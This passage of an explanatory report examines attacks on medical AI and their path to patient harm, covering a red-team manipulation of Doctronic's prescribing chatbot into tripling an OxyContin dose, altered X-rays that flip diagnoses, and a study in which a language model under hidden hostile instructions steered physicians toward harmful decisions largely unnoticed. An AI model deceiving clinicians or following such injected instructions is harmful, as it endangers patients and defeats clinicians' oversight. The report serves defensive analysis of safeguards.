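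The attacker may be the patient. Critics of Doctronic's pilot worry that people with addictions will manipulate the system to get drugs. *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (Axios, March 2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin and describing methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Most such changes ended with the session, but SC Media reports that an altered clinical note could reach a clinician for approval.

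Mindgard didn't test the Utah service, which has extra checks. Doctronic replied that all its programs exclude controlled drugs, whatever the conversation contains. If the exclusion works as described, it would stop the OxyContin attack even when the model is fooled, because a fixed rule outside the model blocks controlled drugs. It would not stop an unsuitable renewal of one of the 190 permitted drugs.

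In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that physicians still took part in every refill decision, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Suspension denied after health professionals call for pause* (2026). That suggests the service had not yet begun to work without doctors, despite earlier reports that it needed none. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Utah also has an agreement with a second company, Legion Health, for refills of some mental health drugs, and that the state is considering outside audits.

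Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. A renewal service can compare each request with what a doctor has already prescribed, but a service that starts antibiotics would have to determine on its own whether the patient has a bacterial infection. Under the pilot's current rules, a doctor would check only the first 250 of those decisions.

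## From a wrong recommendation to patient harm

An altered X-ray does nothing to a patient until someone acts on it. The image has to reach the model and change its answer, the new answer has to change the recommended treatment, and a clinician has to follow the recommendation. Even then, the patient escapes harm if someone corrects the mistake in time or if the wrong treatment happens to do no damage. The chance of harm is therefore a product of six probabilities:

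P(harm) = P(reach) × P(flip) × P(change) × P(follow) × P(persist) × P(hurt)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. P(follow), for instance, is the chance that a clinician follows a recommendation that the attack has made wrong. This could be much lower than the rate at which they follow sound recommendations. In a closed loop, P(follow) is 1.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
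|---|---|---|
| Reach | Someone alters the X-ray before the model reads it | No documented case, so no rate |
| Flip | The model gives a wrong answer | Many laboratory tests, with success often close to 100% for white-box attacks on undefended models |
| Change | The wrong answer changes the recommended treatment | Follows from the rule in the three-class example, but nobody has measured it for ePNa |
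| Follow | A clinician acts on the recommendation | Experiments with biased or hostile AI, but none with altered X-rays |
| Persist | Nobody corrects the error in time | Hospital records of ordinary misdiagnoses |
| Hurt | The wrong treatment injures the patient | Trials and observational studies of antibiotics |

People who object that attackers have simpler ways to do harm are arguing that P(reach) is small. Their objection doesn't affect the other five terms.

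Multiplying the average rate at which an attack changes the model's answer by the average rate at which clinicians follow wrong recommendations can underestimate the danger, because the X-rays that are easiest to attack may also be the ones where clinicians are least likely to object. Suppose half of all X-rays are borderline. A weak attack changes the model's answer on 90% of these, and clinicians follow the wrong recommendation 80% of the time because the image doesn't clearly contradict it. On clear X-rays, the figures are 30% and 20%. Multiplying the averages, 60% and 50%, gives an estimate that clinicians follow a wrong recommendation in 30% of attacks. The true figure is 39%, and it would be 72% if the attacker chose only borderline X-rays.

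### What each wrong answer does to treatment

The three-class model can be wrong in six ways. "Normal" here means lungs without pneumonia, so the patient may still be ill, for example with heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.

| Patient has | Model's answer | Recommendation | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia | Supportive care, no antibiotics | Untreated infection |
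| Bacterial pneumonia | Normal | Look for another cause | Untreated infection, perhaps at home |
| Viral pneumonia | Bacterial pneumonia | Antibiotics | Side effects, resistant bacteria |
| Viral pneumonia | Normal | Look for another cause | Needless tests, less attention to the lungs |
| No pneumonia | Bacterial pneumonia | Antibiotics | Side effects, real cause missed |
| No pneumonia | Viral pneumonia | Supportive care, no antibiotics | Real cause missed |

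Four of the six errors change the decision about antibiotics. A smaller change can also affect that decision without altering the label, if it lowers the probability of bacterial pneumonia below the rule's threshold.

For a patient with bacterial pneumonia, a model's wrong answer of "normal" is probably more dangerous than "viral", because it draws the doctor's attention away from the lungs. A doctor who believes the pneumonia is viral will still watch the patient's breathing and may give antibiotics, as the American Thoracic Society recommends for hospital patients with pneumonia who test positive for a virus.

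But a false "normal" is also easier to catch. If the X-ray shows a clear shadow, a competent reader can see that the lungs aren't normal. A false "viral" is much harder to check against the image, since even the radiologists in the PriMIA study often confused viral and bacterial pneumonia. An attacker who wants to withhold antibiotics therefore has to choose between "normal", which would do more damage, and "viral", which a doctor is less likely to question.

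### When antibiotics come late

Evidence on the effects of withholding antibiotics comes from treatment delays in ordinary care and from trials in children with mild illness, because it would be unethical to run a trial that withheld antibiotics from adults with proven bacterial pneumonia.

Bouam, Binquet and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed diagnosis of pneumonia in the emergency department*, studied 435 adults who came through the emergency department of a French university hospital in 2019 and stayed at least 48 hours with pneumonia. Emergency staff missed the pneumonia in 74 of them (17%). They most often diagnosed bronchitis or a flare-up of chronic lung disease, an unexplained fever, or a viral infection without pneumonia instead. Among patients whose records included an X-ray reading, staff had seen signs of pneumonia in 8% of the missed cases and 81% of the others.

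In the emergency department, 34% of patients with a missed diagnosis still received antibiotics, compared with 75% of those diagnosed promptly. Doctors evidently treat some infections before locating them. This would protect some victims of an attack, because doctors could still see a fever or a raised white cell count when the model gave a false "normal".

Patients with a missed diagnosis died in hospital less often (5.4% against 13.9%), and after adjusting for how ill patients were on arrival, the researchers found no link between the delay and death. This is only weak evidence that a missed diagnosis caused by an attack would be harmless. Staff tended to miss pneumonia in patients who were less ill and whose X-rays showed little, whereas an attacker can produce a false "normal" for a very sick patient with an obvious shadow. Only four patients with missed diagnoses died, too few to rule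 out a substantial effect. The study also covered only patients in hospital, where doctors found the pneumonia within 48 hours, so it couldn't include anyone the emergency department had sent home.

Larger studies of antibiotic timing have had conflicting results. *Strategies to reduce 28-day mortality in adult patients with bacteremia* cites a meta-analysis of 15 cohort studies in which each hour of delay raised the odds of death by 7%. If that rate held for six hours, the odds would rise by half, and a 10% risk of death would become 14%. But the study's own data, from emergency patients with bacteria in the blood, showed no effect of antibiotics within six hours. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia* found higher mortality among the 4,279 intensive care patients who got antibiotics within three hours (26.1%) than among the 3,290 who got them later (21.5%).

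Antibiotics are unlikely to have caused those extra deaths. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, which makes early treatment look dangerous and can hide any harm from delay. In the study of bacteria in the blood, 17.9% of the patients who got early treatment had low blood pressure, compared with 3.3% of those who waited longer. The intensive care study had no measure of severity, so it couldn't correct for such differences. *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, a review of 42 articles, describes eight in which the link between delay and death held only for certain delays or groups of patients. Delay probably does kill some severely ill patients, but these studies can't be used to reliably estimate how many deaths each hour of delay causes.

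Randomised trials avoid this problem, though only in mild disease. *Oral amoxicillin for management of fast breathing or chest indrawing pneumonia* (Pathak, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) combined four trials with 7,699 children under five. All the children had "fast breathing pneumonia", which health workers diagnose by counting breaths, and none had danger signs such as convulsions or an inability to drink. Over 14 days, treatment failed 16% less often with the antibiotic amoxicillin than without antibiotics. In the largest of the four, *Randomized trial of amoxicillin vs. placebo for pneumonia in Pakistan*, treatment failed in 4.9% of children on placebo and 2.6% on amoxicillin, so health workers would have to treat 44 children to prevent one failure. One child died in each group.

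The effect on children with bacterial infections must be larger than the average of 2.3 extra failures per 100 children, because many of the children probably had viral infections, which amoxicillin can't treat. Pathak and colleagues cite evidence that viruses cause about 60% of hospital cases of a more serious form of childhood pneumonia. If 40% of the Pakistani children had bacterial infections and only they benefited from the drug, withholding it caused about 6 extra failures per 100 bacterial cases. The bacterial share may well be lower in such mild illness, which would make the effect per bacterial case larger still.

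The trial's staff also checked for treatment failure during the first three days. A child whom a clinic sends home because of a false "viral" result might have no such follow-up. The low death rate therefore applies to monitored children with mild pneumonia, and can't be applied to an elderly patient alone at home.

### When antibiotics are unnecessary

Doctors already give many patients antibiotics for pneumonia they don't have, so the effects of this error are easier to study. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (Gupta, Flanders and colleagues, 2024) covers 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals. Of these, 2,079 (12%) had fewer than two signs or symptoms of pneumonia or no supporting evidence on a scan or X-ray.

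Most of these patients (88%) took antibiotics for more than three days. Doctors recorded side effects in 2.1% of them, compared with 0.4% of the patients who stopped sooner. The 0.4% represents one patient out of 258, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Deaths, readmissions and serious bowel infections were about equally common in both groups.

A 2017 study found far more side effects. According to Watkins, 298 (20%) of the 1,488 hospital patients on antibiotics in the study had at least one. Of 287 courses of antibiotics that the patients hadn't needed, 56 caused a side effect. Anderson reports that the researchers considered 97% of the side effects clinically significant but attributed no deaths to them. The rate was ten times that in the Michigan study, probably because the Michigan study counted only problems in hospital that a doctor had explicitly blamed on the drug.

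A needless course of antibiotics usually does limited harm to the individual patient. The bigger danger may be that the patient's actual illness goes untreated. Gupta and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia can delay treatment for worsening heart failure or the discovery of lung cancer. Their comparison of long and short courses couldn't measure this risk, because every patient in it had the wrong diagnosis. The ePNa trial couldn't measure it either, because it excluded patients whom emergency staff had diagnosed with pneumonia but who were discharged from hospital with a different diagnosis, such as a blood clot in the lung.

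The Michigan records also give some idea of P(persist). If only 12% of the wrongly diagnosed patients stopped antibiotics within three days, the error lasted longer in the other 88%. But the study included only patients discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia, so it missed those whose doctors had corrected the diagnosis and underestimates how often hospitals catch their errors. The French study overestimates this, because it included missed pneumonias only if doctors found them within 48 hours.

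If an attacked X-ray misleads a model, running the model again on the same file will usually produce the same wrong answer. A new X-ray or a CT scan wouldn't contain the alteration unless the attacker changed that image too. In the French study, 16% of the patients with a prompt diagnosis had a CT scan in the emergency department, compared with 1 of the 74 patients whose pneumonia the staff had missed. This difference is consistent with CT scans revealing pneumonia that X-rays don't show, but a doctor needs some reason to order one.

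### Patients sent home against advice

ePNa's trial provides a striking figure on what can happen when a pneumonia patient who seems to need a hospital bed goes home instead. Dean and colleagues compared two groups of patients whom emergency departments had sent home. Among those for whom ePNa's rules recommended a hospital ward, 7.2% died within 30 days. Among those for whom the rules recommended home care, 0.46% did.

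The rules recommend a ward for patients who are more likely to die, so the two groups would have had different death rates wherever the doctors had sent them. The 16-fold difference in death rates therefore exaggerates the harm of going home. The same difference in severity hides the harm from late antibiotics.

Dean read the notes of 52 randomly chosen patients, a quarter of those who had gone home despite a recommendation for the ward. In 34 of them (65%), the reason for recommending admission was a low oxygen level, and 22 of the 34 had oxygen at home. Twenty of the 52 (38%) had reportedly refused to stay when their clinician told them to. Clinicians had used ePNa for only 10 of the 52. The researchers worked out the recommendation afterwards for the other 42, so clinicians whose patients went home "against advice" had often not seen the advice.

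A fairer comparison would be with similar patients who did go to a ward. After adjustment for severity, mortality among ward patients was 6.0% before ePNa's introduction and 4.6% after it. Dean and colleagues give no adjusted version of the 7.2%, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the gap between 7.2% and 0.46% comes from how ill the patients were. Readmissions also suggest this. In the group with 7.2% mortality, 7.7% came back within a week, compared with 5.7% of those whom the rules recommended for home care. If lack of hospital care had caused most of the deaths, one might expect many more to have come back, although some may have died before they could return, or refused to.

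Even if hospital admission would have saved everyone who died, sending this group home caused at most 7.2 deaths per 100 patients. An attacker who targeted sicker patients could cause more.

The notes also suggest that a false image finding would have changed few of these recommendations. A finger sensor measures oxygen level, so altering an X-ray doesn't affect it. Only 7 of the 52 patients (13%) had fluid around the lungs, a finding that the image model CheXED supplies. ePNa also uses the number of infected lobes, so 13% isn't the exact share of recommendations that a false finding could have changed, but P(change) is probably far lower for ePNa than for the three-class model.

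### Do clinicians catch the error?

In an open loop, harm to the patient depends largely on whether the clinician notices that the recommendation is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers can't measure this bias from records of how often physicians overrule ePNa in normal use, because most of its advice is presumably sound. To measure P(follow), they have to give clinicians bad advice on purpose.

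In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

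Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Predictions from the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), to about 62%.

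Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. For the biased models, it highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the 11.3-point fall without heatmaps could easily be due to chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to see that the model was misbehaving. Many were not looking for misbehaviour, and nearly 67% of the participants hadn't known that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive.

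This experiment closely resembles the three-class example because the clinicians were diagnosing pneumonia with a chest X-ray in front of them. Their accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.7%, so they lost about 15% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. If the biased models were sometimes correct, clinicians must have followed the wrong predictions more often than that, so 15% is a rough lower estimate of P(follow).

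Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diseases the patient didn't have. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often they would accept that a sick patient's lungs are clear. Doctors already tend to overdiagnose pneumonia. In Michigan, three-quarters of the wrongly diagnosed patients had no supporting evidence on imaging and received antibiotics anyway. A false "bacterial pneumonia" would reinforce that tendency, which a false "normal" would have to overcome.

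It was also an online survey. The participants couldn't examine the patient again, order another test or phone a radiologist, all of which would help catch an error. On the other hand, they had no patients waiting and hadn't spent months using the model and finding it reliable.

### When the AI argues back

An experiment from October 2026 found a much larger effect when a language model was instructed to mislead physicians. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and diseases. The physicians used the model to help them make a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer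 them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards options that a panel of experts had judged harmful.

| Result | Helpful instructions | Hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Physicians with more clinical experience were not clearly better protected.

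This is strong evidence against relying on a doctor's final say as the only protection from a hostile language model, but weaker evidence about altered X-rays. Over a series of decisions, the hostile model could answer a doubtful physician and try a new argument when the first one failed, whereas a classifier that has misread an X-ray gives only a label and a percentage. The 2% is also the rate for physicians with a helpful AI. Physicians working alone might have done worse, so part of the gap may come from losing that help rather than from harm the hostile model caused.

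A vision-language model given an altered X-ray falls between the two. It can supply written evidence for a wrong diagnosis, as GPT-4.1 did in the test with altered X-rays, but it has no instruction to deceive anyone. If the doctor mentioned a blood result that didn't fit, this model might change its answer, whereas the hostile model's instructions in the experiment gave it a reason to explain the result away.

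Training may not protect physicians from an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients, and about 70% did. Those who received answers containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free answers. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

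Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In practice, clinicians are likely to see an image model's suggestion first, because the model finishes long before a radiologist's report arrives.

### What a radiologist can see

Clinicians might also catch an attack by noticing that something is wrong with the image. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested this with fabricated X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America published their study in its journal in March 2026 and described it in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*. Seventeen radiologists from six countries first rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various parts of the body and gave diagnoses, without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of the images.

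According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images when the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. The other ten had looked at 77 fakes without mentioning them. Once told about the fakes, the radiologists could tell real from generated images 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a separate set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from a generator called RoentGen, they were right 70% of the time. Radiologists with more years of experience were no more accurate.

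Radiologists would find an X-ray with one-shade changes much harder to spot than the generated images, which had signs such as overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that were too symmetrical. An altered X-ray still shows the real patient's crooked spine and old fractures. Also, half the images in the study were fake, but an attacked X-ray in a hospital might be the only one among thousands.

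A radiologist can catch the error without recognising the tampering. If an attacker adds invisible noise to an X-ray with pneumonia, the pneumonia stays visible. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue that experts may find such attacks easy to catch because the model's answer doesn't match the image, but they didn't test this. The text-guided attack on chest X-rays offers some support, since the one clinician who checked the images altered for collapsed lung read nearly all of them the same way as the originals.

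The mammogram study tested a harder case, in which the attacker changes the visible signs of disease. The researchers trained an image generator to remove cancerous tissue from mammograms or insert it. These changes reversed a diagnosis model's answer on 69.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly, including 42 of the 44 from which the generator had removed a cancer. Five breast radiologists then tried to pick out the real images from a mixture of real and altered ones. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images.

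The radiologists also mistook genuine mammograms for altered ones, with two of the five correctly recognising only 61% and 65% of the genuine images. The researchers then showed them 100 genuine images beside their altered versions and retested them. One radiologist clearly improved, recognising 51% of the altered images instead of 35% while still accepting nearly all the genuine ones. Another recognised more of the altered images (65%, up from 51%) but fewer of the genuine ones (49%, down from 65%), and so had mainly become more suspicious. The least experienced got worse at spotting altered images, dropping from 44% to 27%.

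These radiologists only had to judge whether an image was real, not diagnose the patient, and mammograms differ from chest X-rays. Still, the study shows why the kind of alteration matters. A doctor can use the image to catch the model's error when the attacker has only added invisible noise. But if the attacker has changed the visible signs of disease, the image agrees with the model's wrong answer, and the doctor needs other evidence to catch the error, such as an earlier image or the patient's symptoms.

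Catching an error caused by invisible noise also requires someone who can read the X-ray to do so before acting on the model's recommendation. An urgent care clinic may have no radiologist, and emergency physicians tend to be less accurate than radiologists at reading X-rays for pneumonia. Even a good radiologist would have little basis in the X-ray for overruling "viral" in favour of "bacterial". Because that error is the hardest to see, clinicians would have to rely on blood tests, cultures and the patient's progress to find it.

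### Numbers for one path through the chain

For needless antibiotics, there is enough evidence to try some numbers. Take patients without pneumonia whose X-rays an attacker has already altered, so that P(reach) is 1. Assume a white-box attack on an undefended three-class model, so that P(flip) and P(change) are close to 1. For P(follow), use 15% from the biased models as a low value and 49% from the hostile language model as a high one. The Michigan study gives 88% for P(persist), which is probably too high. For P(hurt), the two studies of side effects give about 2% and 20%. Then

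low estimate: 0.15 × 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.3%

high estimate: 0.49 × 0.88 × 0.20 = 8.6%

Between 3 and 86 of every 1,000 attacked patients would suffer a side effect. The range is wide because the evidence for P(follow) comes from other kinds of bad advice and the two studies of side effects give different results. The estimate also leaves out harm from the illness that the false diagnosis hides.

Missed bacterial pneumonia is likely to do more harm, but its harm can't be calculated the same way. The trials in children show what happens without antibiotics when the disease is mild and the children are monitored, and the French study covers only patients already in hospital. No study here estimates how likely a clinic is to correct a false "normal" after sending the patient home, or how likely the patient is to die if it doesn't.

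For the average patient, P(reach) matters more than all these uncertainties. If attackers altered one X-ray in 10,000, even the high estimate would mean one side effect for every 116,000 X-rays from patients without pneumonia. Ordinary misdiagnosis did far more harm in Michigan. Doctors there treated 17,290 patients for pneumonia and recorded side effects in 39 who had been wrongly diagnosed, or about one in 440 of those treated. The rarity of attacks doesn't protect a patient whom an attacker has chosen, so whether that patient is harmed depends entirely on the steps that follow.

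## Safeguards for clinical use

A hospital can interrupt an attack at any of the six steps between an altered X-ray and an injured patient. Digitally signing images makes an altered one less likely to reach the model, and a follow-up phone call two days later makes a wrong treatment less likely to continue. The chance of harm is the product of the six steps' probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the chance of harm. A hospital can therefore begin with whichever is cheapest to reduce.

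Combining safeguards works less well if they tend to fail together. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of retinal photographs, notes that arbitration between AI and human readers can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. Two checks on the same altered X-ray may fail for the same reason, but a blood test doesn't depend on the image.

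### Keeping altered images away from the model

A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed an image since the scanner produced it. Finlayson and colleagues wanted devices to store a hash of each image, which is a short code calculated from the file. To add a signature, the scanner signs the hash with a private key that stays inside the device. The diagnosis software then recalculates the hash and uses the scanner's public key to check that the signature matches. Changing one pixel by one shade gives a different hash, so the check detects invisible noise as well as it detects crude edits. Knowing about the check doesn't help an attacker who lacks the private key, which is a large advantage over the detectors that adaptive attackers have beaten.

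DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has supported digital signatures since 2001, but *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) reports that very few scanners can add them. Because most of their equipment can't use signatures, hospitals have little reason to demand them, and without that demand manufacturers have little reason to build the feature. Someone also has to issue and renew the keys for each device, and in 2020 there was no accepted standard for doing this in an image archive. *CT-GAN* (2019), a study of tampering with CT scans, calls a signature from the scanner the best way to detect such an attack, but its researchers had never seen an archive use one. Both accounts are several years old, so a hospital should check whether its own scanners can sign images. If a scanner can't, a small computer beside it can add the signature,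 though the link between the two stays unprotected.

A digital signature can't reveal changes made to an image before it was signed. If a technician adjusts the contrast until the model reports disease and the image is then signed, the signature will be valid. An attacker can also delete a signature, and staff may not notice in a hospital that still accepts unsigned images from older scanners. The software could refuse every unsigned X-ray, but then a radiologist would have to read those images without it. No one appears to have measured how many attacks signing prevents in a working hospital.

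A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image's pixels. One kind breaks when someone alters the image, and it is harder to delete than a signature. However, the pattern also changes the image that the model reads. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, tested this on chest X-rays classed as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. The lightest watermark lowered a small network's accuracy from 96.8% to 95.3%, and the heaviest lowered it to 78.7%. Two larger networks lost less than a percentage point with the lightest watermark and 14 to 16 points with the heaviest.

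These figures are for the most damaging position of each watermark, in networks that had not trained on watermarked images. A hospital that retrained its model and kept the pattern away from the lungs would probably lose less. Even so, by the break-even formula from Raff and colleagues, a loss of 1.5 points would be worthwhile only if attackers altered at least 1.5% of images and the watermark stopped every attack. *Nested Attention Network for Robust Medical Image Segmentation Under Digital Watermarking* describes the effect of watermarks on medical AI as a significant concern. Watermarks also have no common standard. A signature does not change the pixels, so it is the better choice where the equipment supports it.

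Access rights determine who can alter an image. Eichelberg and colleagues recommend giving each person only the access their job requires and keeping an audit trail of who did what. Medical imaging was slow to adopt such controls. Until 2004, DICOM had no way for a workstation to send the archive the identity of the user requesting an image. A technician has to add new X-rays but seldom needs to replace stored ones, so a hospital could require a second person's approval for replacements. This would hinder an insider who tampers with stored images, but not one who alters images before storing them. The main drawback is that in an emergency, someone may lack a permission they urgently need.

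Limiting queries makes it harder to design an attack by trial and error. Few patients have more than a handful of chest X-rays in a day. If the software accepted ten images per patient per day, a black-box attack that needed 1,000 queries would take 100 days on one patient's record. The limit would also expose a technician who keeps resubmitting an image with different contrast settings. Such a limit is inexpensive, but it can't stop an attack developed on a substitute model and then transferred.

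Hospitals should also protect the model's files, because an attacker with the parameters can calculate an attack directly. Encryption and restricted access make theft harder, and a digital signature lets the software reject a model that someone has altered. These measures are easier to maintain on one central server than in a federated network, where every hospital holds a copy. They give limited protection to a model built from a well-known public neural network.

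### Testing the model and watching it in use

Before a hospital buys a model, specialists who know all its defences should attack it, and the developer should publish the results. The results should state how far the attacks could change each pixel, because a model that resists changes of one shade may fail when pixels change by three shades. The developer should report changes in recommended treatment as well as diagnosis, since an attack can remove the recommendation for antibiotics without changing the diagnosis.

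Published tests help hospitals avoid defences that fail once attackers know about them. The tests provide little information about input changes outside the tested limit, such as a large shift in contrast, and the developer has to repeat them for each new version. Publication also gives attackers some information, but a hospital can't judge a robustness claim without details of the test. Adversarial training can reduce the probability that an attack changes the model's output, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary patients.

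Once the model is in use, the hospital can track how often it refers cases to clinicians. Suppose a clinic X-rays 200 patients a week and the model normally refers 10% of them, or 20. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4, so more than 32 referrals in a week would be unusual. Tracking referrals would expose an attacker who tried to flood the clinic with uncertain cases, but not one who prevented a single patient's referral, because 19 referrals in a week is normal.

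Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the current model's answers with those of its earlier versions and of other companies' models, and asking radiologists to review the cases where the models disagree. They designed the method to detect poisoned training data but have not tested it. It may help less with altered X-rays, since an attack on one model often works on similar ones.

### Does reading text as well as the image help?

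When a model uses a patient's notes as well as the X-ray, an attacker may not control all of its input. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, tested whether this makes the model harder to fool. They trained models to label patients as normal or abnormal, using a public collection of 3,999 records from Indiana University, each with a frontal X-ray, a side X-ray and a written report.

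The models combined the image and text in three ways. Early fusion merges the features extracted from both and classifies them together. Late fusion trains separate image and text classifiers, then learns how much weight to give each one's output. The simplest method adds the two classifiers' scores. The table gives the F1 score out of 100, which is high only if a model detects most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The image attack used projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the text attack replaced words with supposed synonyms.

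| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Added scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Image only | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| Text only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Image and text | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

A classifier that used only the images scored 0 under the same image attack. Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining inputs makes models more robust, and the results for both early and late fusion support this when only the image is attacked. Simply adding the image and text scores gave little protection, probably because the attack made the image score extreme enough to outweigh the text score.

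An attacker who controls both the image and the text defeats these models. Changing the text alone was enough to reduce the late-fusion model's score to 33.0, slightly below the text classifier's 37.3. The late-fusion model evidently relied mostly on the text, which made it resistant to altered images but vulnerable to altered reports. The text was the radiologist's own report, including the conclusion, so it nearly contained the answer. A clinic that uses a model because no radiologist is available would not have such a report.

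The attacks could have been stronger. Late fusion scored 42.8 when the researchers combined the altered text with a one-step image attack, higher than with the altered text alone. The image changes must have partly undone the effect of the text changes, and an attacker who designed both together would probably do more damage. However, a person could easily have spotted the altered text, which in one report described part of the chest as "unmortgaged".

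Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that a system with several inputs must be shown to outperform the best single test and must cope with missing data. Fusing all the evidence into one score also creates a security risk, because an attacker may be able to change the recommendation by altering a single input. A separate rule can instead block the recommendation whenever the X-ray and the other evidence disagree.

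### Independent evidence and fixed limits

In the three-class example, such a rule could use oxygen level and two blood measurements, C-reactive protein and white cell count. If the oxygen level is low, or both blood measurements are raised, the software must not recommend withholding antibiotics and must pass the case to a clinician. An altered X-ray alone could then no longer decide these patients' treatment, which lowers P(change).

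The rule misses patients with bacterial pneumonia whose results look mild, and it fails if the attacker can also change the results in the record. It requires a blood test and some waiting. It will also flag many patients who actually have viral pneumonia, since a severe viral infection can lower oxygen levels too.

A radiologist's reading is independent evidence as long as the radiologist hasn't seen the model's answer. However, it protects much better against a false "normal" result than against a false "viral" one.

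Limits on drugs and doses should be set in ordinary software outside the model, where an altered image or an injected sentence can't change them. The software can check each recommendation against a list of permitted drugs, the patient's allergies, and the maximum dose for the patient's weight and kidney function. Doctronic's ban on controlled drugs is one such limit. A maximum dose would stop an attack that triples the dose, but not one that selects a permitted drug for the wrong patient or withholds a drug. To catch withheld treatment, pneumonia software also needs a minimum, such as the rule on oxygen and blood results. Some patients will need treatment outside the limits, so a pharmacist or senior doctor must be able to approve exceptions.

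Many harmful recommendations still fall within fixed limits, so software should not act alone on decisions that nobody can undo. A patient sent home may not come back, and a nurse can't withdraw a drug after injecting it. Letting software order a repeat X-ray or a blood test on its own is more acceptable, because a needless one does little harm. Requiring a clinician's approval takes time and protects the patient only if the clinician actually considers the case.

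### Reading the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer

The experiment with biased models provided little evidence about false "normal" answers. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested these directly in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided which patients needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had invented the results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong. The table gives the error rates on those 12 X-rays.

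| Session | Missed cancers when the AI result was "normal" | False alarms when the AI result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspected disease | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the model wrongly called an X-ray normal, the share of cancers that radiologists missed rose by 18 to 30 percentage points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis covered only five radiologists and four X-rays with this error. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the boxes' apparent benefit. The study tested lung cancer rather than pneumonia, but the result makes it hard to argue that radiologists would usually notice when a model wrongly clears a patient's lungs.

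*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the effect of AI suggestions on 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

One remedy is to have clinicians record their own reading before they see the model's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who had made an initial assessment and found that wrong AI advice led them into error only about 7% of the time. The figure may be lower because the task was different, rather than because the pathologists made their own assessment first.

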